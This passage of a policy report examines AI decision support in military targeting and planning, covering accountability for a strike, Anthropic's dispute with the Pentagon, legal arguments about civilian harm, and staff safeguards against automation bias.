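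None of the four kinds of accountability has worked well so far. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. An honest mistake about a target usually isn't a war crime, but failing to take feasible precautions can still break the law of war, so the legal judgment depends heavily on what the planners knew and checked. As of late September, the US military hadn't officially accepted responsibility.

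Public explanations have also been scarce. Within two weeks of the strike, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon to request them, and the House letter asked whether AI had identified the school. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* describes how little the leaders of the responsible committee knew in March.

Investigators traced the 2019 note, so they could reconstruct at least part of the chain. But Egypt Independent reported that by early July the military had not begun a standard review in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A separate investigation was interviewing people involved in the strike.

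Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could be a good use of AI because software can search far more notes and images than a tired analyst can. But staff could repeat the original mistake if they again assume that the absence of a warning means there is no problem. A named officer should be responsible for confirming that the check took place and covered the relevant databases.

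On 16 September, three days before the reports about the inquiry, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes their concern that AI leaves people less time to intervene. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes, and describes experts as divided over whether existing law is sufficient.

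### A developer that learned afterwards

A developer can hardly answer for a use it doesn't know about. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense One reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid. The role of Claude, Anthropic's model, isn't public. It could have ranged from summarising documents to comparing options, and a developer would need to test for those uses in very different ways.

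A former senior military official told Defense One that AI companies can't give units the detailed support they need to understand when the tools are reliable. The official guessed that a company might have one or two people on site, if any.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who may set limits on the military's use of the company's AI. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give the military unrestricted access because he was concerned about domestic mass surveillance and fully automated attacks. The Pentagon replied that it didn't intend to remove human oversight but wouldn't let a company impose conditions on the military. In March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump had barred the company's products from federal use, and the Pentagon began to replace them, though military planners in the Middle East were still using them that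 month.

In June, NSPM-11 made the government's position general policy. Crowell & Moring report that it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. It also requires contract terms that prevent companies from blocking, disabling or materially changing an AI system that national security agencies depend on. The models the Pentagon added to GenAI.mil at the end of August came from OpenAI and xAI, so there was little outward sign of a reconciliation by then.

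The government reasonably argues that a headquarters can't risk losing its planning software in the middle of an operation, and that voters can't remove a company's executives. But it is harder to hold a company responsible for a use it can't see or refuse, so officials who insist on unrestricted access should take on the duty to test the system for each job they give it. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers still share responsibility, and that their decisions matter more as systems become more autonomous. Developers can at least disclose what they haven't tested, as an Anthropic official did about target lists.

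### Harm without a mistake

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that decision support could make war much more destructive even if the records are current, the software is accurate and an officer checks every target properly. The law of war never obliges a force to strike every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process more targets. Software that produces targets faster removes the limit on finding and processing them, and lets armies come closer to the maximum that the law allows.

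Proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, doesn't easily prevent a rise in total civilian deaths because lawyers normally apply it to each attack separately. In an earlier example, faster target production raised the number of strikes from 80 a year to 1,825. If each strike was expected to kill two civilians, the expected yearly toll would rise from 160 to 3,650, yet each strike might still pass the test. In that case, command responsibility would not apply because nobody would have committed a crime. Commanders and governments could still owe the public an explanation for the total number of deaths.

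Shereshevsky and Shany consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision support. One rule would presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. Another would allow civilian harm only when the target was especially valuable. In the example, a limit of five expected deaths per strike would change nothing, because every strike is below it. A high-value rule could reduce the total civilian harm, but someone would have to define "high value". Shereshevsky also warns that stricter limits could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

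The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky acknowledges, and it assumes that the rate of target production is what limits an army's attacks. If a force has missiles for only 500 strikes, it can't carry out 1,825 attacks, even with a list of 18,250 targets. The longer list might even reduce harm by letting the commander choose 500 targets far from any homes. Whether the commander does so depends on priorities that come from outside the software, unless a programmer built them into the ranking.

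Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without these systems, since they might strike as many targets as their staffs could find by hand. Researchers could examine this by comparing similar units before and after they received the software, if armed forces released each unit's weapons supply and the number of targets it found, rejected and struck. The theory would look much stronger if strikes rose while the supply of weapons stayed the same, but a rise in targets found without a rise in strikes would count against it.

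## Planning procedures that keep disagreement visible

A commander can't give reasons for a choice if the plan reads so smoothly that the choice goes unnoticed. Planners and researchers have proposed several procedures to keep such choices visible, and a planner at US Forces Japan has described one in use.

### Three roles at US Forces Japan

US Forces Japan keeps forces ready for war, manages an alliance, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. Denzel describes how its planners used language models to draft descriptions of the command's roles, missions and functions. They mostly used Claude Sonnet inside Maven, on classified networks, and also tried other models through a service called Ask Sage.

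Every draft was tidy but broke down somewhere, usually because it made one role serve another. A draft built around readiness for war, for instance, might treat diplomacy as a way to secure bases and leave out diplomatic work unrelated to bases. New drafts took little effort, so the planners could produce several, find where each one failed and ask why. They concluded that the mission caused the problem, not their prompts, because the command works at the policy, strategic and tactical levels and each has its own logic. They recommended accepting three roles, each with its own missions and functions, along with the inconsistency between them, and the commander agreed. They did not submit a single best draft or a menu of the leading ones.

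The case shows that planners can use drafts that take little effort to produce to find a conflict as well as to hide one. It doesn't show that they needed the models, because the account comes from one participant, no other team did the same work without AI, and the planners presumably knew that the command's duties conflicted before they opened Maven.

The outcome also fits awkwardly with Denzel's own argument that a commander has to put one purpose above the others. Three roles with separate priorities don't settle which role comes first when all three need the same people in the same week. Denzel answers that the commander can still set priorities within each role, and that the headquarters exists to coordinate the three. That may be right for a permanent command, but the brigade at the river can't settle the matter this way because it has only one force to send.

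Denzel has also seen staffs agree that judgment can't be automated and then treat a coherent AI recommendation as a decision. Denzel therefore wants changes in behaviour that an outsider could audit, such as a briefing that shows each AI-generated framing and where it fails.

### Seven safeguards

The table lists seven changes that a staff could make, several of them from officers who have planned with these tools.

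| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers write their own estimates first | Anchoring on the model's answer | Time at the start of planning | Experiments on civilians, with mixed results |
| The model supplies questions instead of plans | A staff that never looks beyond the first draft | Time spent on weak questions | One inconclusive experiment |
| Briefings show the spread of views and the strongest minority case | A single answer that hides a divided staff | Longer briefings | Argument |
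| Officers label facts, forecasts and value choices | All three arrive in the same confident tone | Disputes over labels | Argument, with indirect experimental support |
| A named officer validates each product | Polished errors that nobody owns | Hours of skilled checking | One exercise without a comparison group |
| Staffs train on cases where the model fails | Trust in the wrong answers | Training days, and examples that go out of date | Argument, with indirect experimental support |
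| The commander records reasons for accepting or rejecting advice | Nobody can later explain the decision | A few minutes, and some reasons written only for the file | Argument |

### Writing before looking

If officers read a model's estimate before they form their own, they may seem to agree more than they do. Suppose their independent estimates of when the enemy reserve will reach the river run from 14 to 34 hours, and the model's figure is 30. If each officer moves halfway towards 30, the estimates run from 22 to 32 hours, which is half the original range, even if the model's figure has no basis.

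In a test by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists moved on average 51% of the way towards the AI's estimate, whether the move would make their answer better or worse. They had all judged the same images without the AI before, so an earlier judgment doesn't prevent anchoring. But a written estimate does preserve the original disagreement if someone collects it before the discussion starts.

The order in which people see information still matters. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment on product reviews in which an AI summary shifted people's ratings more when they read it before other users' reviews than after. The users' reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second.

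The most relevant test for a planning staff is in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026). They gave 393 people a set of documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic problem. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a language model for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

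Given 30 minutes, people who began without the model wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than people who had it from the start. Given 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. People's ratings of their own thinking hardly differed between the groups, so a staff probably can't tell from its own impressions whether it brought the model in too early.

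*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on measures that make people stop and think, such as having them commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's. In one-off decisions, these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three such measures made no difference. That task is closer to intelligence work than most of the puzzles in this research, because it involves forecasting a person's behavior from incomplete records.

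### Questions instead of plans

Officers still make the plan when a language model is used to ask questions. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, observes that the US military trains leaders to speak up in planning sessions, but that rank and culture often suppress dissent. Perry suggests that language models could act as devil's advocates, but doesn't test the idea.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking reviewers questions, though on office writing tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-produced plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained one planted error each, such as steps in the wrong order. Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed,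 a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

The group given assumption questions accepted flawed work least often, and the group given "what if" questions accepted it most often. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that assumption questions are better than none. In a regression that adjusted for differences between people, the odds of an accurate review were less than half as high with assumption questions as with no questions. Asking both kinds gave no extra benefit.

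Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. The 101st Airborne brigade's question about an attack that breaks through early was a "what if" question. This kind of question may work better when a whole staff argues about its own plan than when one person reviews a machine's plan. But a headquarters shouldn't choose its questions by what officers like, because Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research, the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating.

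### Showing the split and labelling the parts

When a staff divides six to four, the commander should see both the split and the best case for the smaller side. No experiment cited here tests this practice on a military staff. Its main support is the argument that a commander can't weigh an objection left out of the briefing.

The display could mislead if a model wrote a persuasive case for a view that nobody on the staff holds, so an officer who believes the minority case should write it, with the number of supporters shown beside it. Replies from several models also shouldn't count as separate votes, because the models' errors are correlated.

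Labels distinguish facts, forecasts and value choices, which a model can put in one paragraph without any change of tone. For example, "the battalion has four days of water" is a fact, "the reserve will stay put" is a forecast, and "the bridge matters more" is a value choice. Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for predictions that don't follow from physical laws, and a staff can apply that rule only if it knows which sentences are predictions.

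An officer should set the labels, because a model that has guessed a figure may also label it a fact. Each fact should carry its source and time so that it is quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A source line makes a water report that easy to check, but nothing comparable exists for the enemy's intentions. The model's own reasons are a poor substitute. Probasco and colleagues warn that these reasons tend to match what users expect and can make them more willing to accept bad advice. In the Israeli targeting experiment, added source data raised trust in AI, but more trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

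### Names, failures and reasons

The three captains who describe the 101st Airborne rotation for the Modern War Institute want a named validator for every kind of product, version control, and a single authoritative set of data. They say a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it at all. Their section chiefs caught dangerous errors, which supports the call for validators. The claim that adopting AI without these safeguards is worse than not adopting it is untested, since no brigade in the exercise worked without validators.

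Validation works best for facts that someone can look up. A logistics officer can confirm a fuel figure. With a forecast, the officer can confirm only that the staff has stated its basis and the range of opinion. A validator who finds no errors for weeks may also stop checking closely.

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to make the models fail in training before using them in operations, so that they see the limits for themselves. They say an officer who no longer understands the plan should stop and work without the machine until the understanding returns, because the officer has to brief the plan and answer for the consequences. They also want staffs to rehearse without the tools, in case the enemy cuts the connection.

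In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice more often. This gives the training idea some indirect support, though the payment may have caused part of the effect. The failures shown in training also have to come from the model in use, because a staff that has practised catching an old model's arithmetic errors may relax when a new model calculates correctly but misjudges something else.

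No experiment supports having commanders write down their reasons, though the record would help an inquiry. The danger is that the model ends up drafting that record too. If commanders have to write three sentences themselves, as the Army already expects for the commander's intent, they will at least have had to find a reason.

### Rules for the headquarters as a whole

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover most decision support, so for now these habits depend largely on individual commanders. CSET recommends five measures that would make some of them routine.

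The first is a set of criteria for when and where a unit may use a system, with the option to withdraw it as conditions change. Probasco and colleagues compare this with the Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's gun that can fire on its own, though crews allow this only under strict conditions. The second is training and qualification for operators, with formal examinations for those who support lethal decisions. The third is frequent recertification of the whole unit, using logs of the system's performance. The fourth is a Responsible AI officer, modeled on a unit's safety officer, who advises colleagues and reports problems. The fifth is a central record of incidents and harms, part of which the military would publish.

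These measures are practical because they borrow from safety practices that armed forces already use, but the report doesn't test them on planning staffs. They also suit some failures better than others. For example, an incident record would include a wrong water figure but would probably miss a balanced plan that hid a choice from the commander, because nothing in such a plan is false and nobody would know to report it.

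A newer CSET report, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), proposes teams at the combatant commands to help with data and evaluation. It also makes the bolder proposal of using decision-support systems in command centres during real operations, so that users can develop good practice. The report studies ammunition supply and the planning of air sorties, where much of the answer can be checked. Learning during operations is more defensible for these tasks than for judgments about the enemy, where a staff might never discover its mistake. The report also finds that individual units keep much of the necessary data in their own slides and spreadsheets, so even information labelled "fact" in good faith may come from an old file.

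### A pilot headquarters

Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for different AI-enabled staff designs. They expect AI to shrink the part of a staff that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates and answers for it. A smaller headquarters is harder for an enemy to find, but it may fail when the network goes down or a section chief is lost, because nobody is left to take over.

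Small staffs can also reduce disagreement. If one officer with AI agents replaces five analysts, the commander loses four people who might have read the reports differently, and the agents won't necessarily replace that variety. The pilot should measure variety of interpretation alongside speed. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* compares three AI-enabled models that could replace the staff structure in use since Napoleon's time, and the pilot could test these.

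A single headquarters can't determine which design is best, because its results also depend on its commander and staff. It would learn more by switching between designs, and between versions with and without the safeguards, over a series of exercises with errors planted in the drafts. There is little time for this because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, Defense Secretary Hegseth has told the Army to put AI into command and control at theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027.

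### One planning cycle

The brigade in the earlier invented example has to choose between a bridge and a surrounded battalion. Like the 101st Airborne brigade, it has about 23 hours to produce an order.

| Hours | What the staff does | Time the safeguards add |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | An AI tool extracts tasks and deadlines from the higher headquarters' order. The operations officer checks them and sends out a warning order. | None |
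| 1–2 | Ten officers write their own estimates before they open any AI draft. | 40 minutes |
| 2–6 | An AI tool drafts the mission analysis. Section chiefs check the figures and label facts, forecasts and value choices. | 45 minutes |
| 6–11 | Officers build the courses of action at the map. A model supplies questions about what each one assumes. | 30 minutes |
| 11–12 | An officer from the minority writes its case. | 30 minutes |
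| 12–13 | The commander reads the results, decides and records the reasons. | 15 minutes |
| 13–23 | An AI tool drafts the order, and named officers validate each part. | 60 minutes |

In the third hour, the AI draft again gives the battalion six days of water instead of four. The logistics officer, who has just written "four days" in their own estimate, notices the mismatch, checks the source of the draft's figure and finds that it is an old report. Without that estimate, the officer might have missed the error.

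By the twelfth hour, the staff has ruled out splitting the force. The commander gets one page:

| Kind | Question | What the staff knows or thinks | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | How much water does the battalion have? | Four days' supply, by its own report at 06:00 today | Logistics officer |
| Forecast | If the bridge comes first, will the brigade reach the battalion in time? | Estimates from 55% to 90%, with 80% in the middle | Operations officer |
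| Forecast | If the battalion comes first, will the brigade reach it in time? | Estimates from 90% to 99%, with 95% in the middle | Operations officer |
| Forecast | Will the enemy reserve move within three days? | Estimates from 20% to 70%, with 35% in the middle. The highest is the intelligence officer's, who points to fuel trucks seen near the reserve. | Intelligence officer |
| Value choice | Is holding the bridge 28 hours sooner worth the added risk to the battalion? | Six officers would take the bridge first, three would relieve the battalion and one would wait a day | Commander |

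The minority case appears below the table in the words of the engineer officer, who would relieve the battalion first. The officer argues that the brigade can make up for a late crossing but not for a lost battalion, and that the 80% figure depends on the fight for the bridge going roughly to plan.

The page shows the commander that putting the bridge first gains 28 hours but, on the middle estimates, raises the chance of losing the battalion from 5% to 20%. On the most pessimistic estimate, that chance is 45%. The page contains no recommendation from a model.

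The commander chooses the bridge but adds a condition based on the minority's view. If the brigade doesn't hold the bridge 24 hours after the attack begins, the whole force will turn to the road. The written record shows that the division's crossing depends on the bridge, that the commander accepts a risk of about one in five to the battalion, and that the staff used the software's route timings but rejected its water figure. If the battalion is lost, an inquiry can see what the commander knew and chose, and who disagreed.

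### The price in hours

In this example the safeguards take 3 hours and 40 minutes, about 16% of the cycle. Officers adopted AI largely to save time, so it is reasonable to object that such procedures use up much of the time saved. If the enemy plans faster, a headquarters may never get to use its better plan.

The usual reply is that staffs should use the time they save on drafting to exercise judgment. The captains at the Modern War Institute call this "cognitive time" and value it more than the speed itself, and Denzel thinks faster drafting should lead commanders and staffs to slow down. But the captains don't say how long their brigade would have needed without AI, so nobody can tell whether the tools saved more than 3 hours and 40 minutes.

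The experiment by Zhi and colleagues supports the reply only when people begin without the model. A longer time limit greatly improved the essays of people who began on their own, but it brought little benefit to people who had the model from the start. Extra hours may therefore do little for a staff that has already settled on a machine's draft. The experiment supports the objection when time is very short, since people with only 10 minutes did better if they had the model from the start. A brigade could keep a second, shorter procedure for such cases, in which the model drafts at once and officers check only the two or three facts on which the plan depends. The commander should decide beforehand how short the time must be to justify the switch, because a tired staff will usually feel rushed.

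The reply also assumes that the headquarters keeps the staff time that the software saves. Probasco and colleagues warn that organisations may respond to faster tools by cutting staff and pressing commanders to "do more with less". A brigade that loses a third of its planners because software drafts faster will have no one free to write the minority case.
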